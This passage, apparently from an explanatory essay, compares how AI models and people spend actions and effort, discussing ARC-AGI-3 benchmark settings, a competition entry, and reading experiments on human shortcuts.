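A likely explanation is that, without the adapter, the model had to work out again what it had already learned about the game, much as the models in the counting experiment recounted their letters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score in July by keeping its reasoning and compressing long conversations. People remember a game from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another.

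Some of the foundation's other measures do count computation. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, and its competition limits entrants' hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files so they wouldn't have to work them out again.

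These scores are good evidence that the best models are at least as efficient with actions as people. They don't show much about how models allocate those actions, because a model could match the human total on a level while exploring and planning at different points than people do. The foundation has published step-by-step records of all 342 human attempts at the public games, so researchers could check this by comparing where in a game people and models use their actions.

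### Should a model divide its effort as people do?

What counts as human-like efficiency depends on what the model is for. Psychologists who use a language model to study people want it to succeed and fail where people do, so a model that never misread a sentence would be worse for that purpose. Emura and Sugawara cite several experiments in which restricting a model's memory made it better at predicting how long people take to read a text.

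Someone who uses a model as a tool mostly wants right answers, and human shortcuts give those only in conditions that suit the shortcuts. A reader who ignores grammar and always chooses the plausible meaning will understand 99 percent of sentences with very little effort if only one in a hundred is implausible. In Emura and Sugawara's experiment, where half of the sentences were implausible, the same reader would understand only half. Proofreading a contract is more like the experiment. If a drafting error makes the landlord pay rent to the tenant, this reader will assume the usual meaning and miss the error.

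Some human habits would still be worth copying. People tend to give up on hopeless attempts, while models often prolong them. People also come to need less effort for things they do every day. Both habits would reduce a model's computation without obviously making it less accurate, provided that it could tell a hopeless attempt from a slow one.

Human-like allocation of effort could also make models easier to work with. People expect a colleague to take longer on a hard question than an easy one, and an instant reply to a hard question makes them suspicious. If a model's effort followed the same pattern, users could read a long pause as a sign of difficulty. That doesn't work with a model that writes at length about 2 + 2, or with one that has learned to do in a moment what takes a person an hour.
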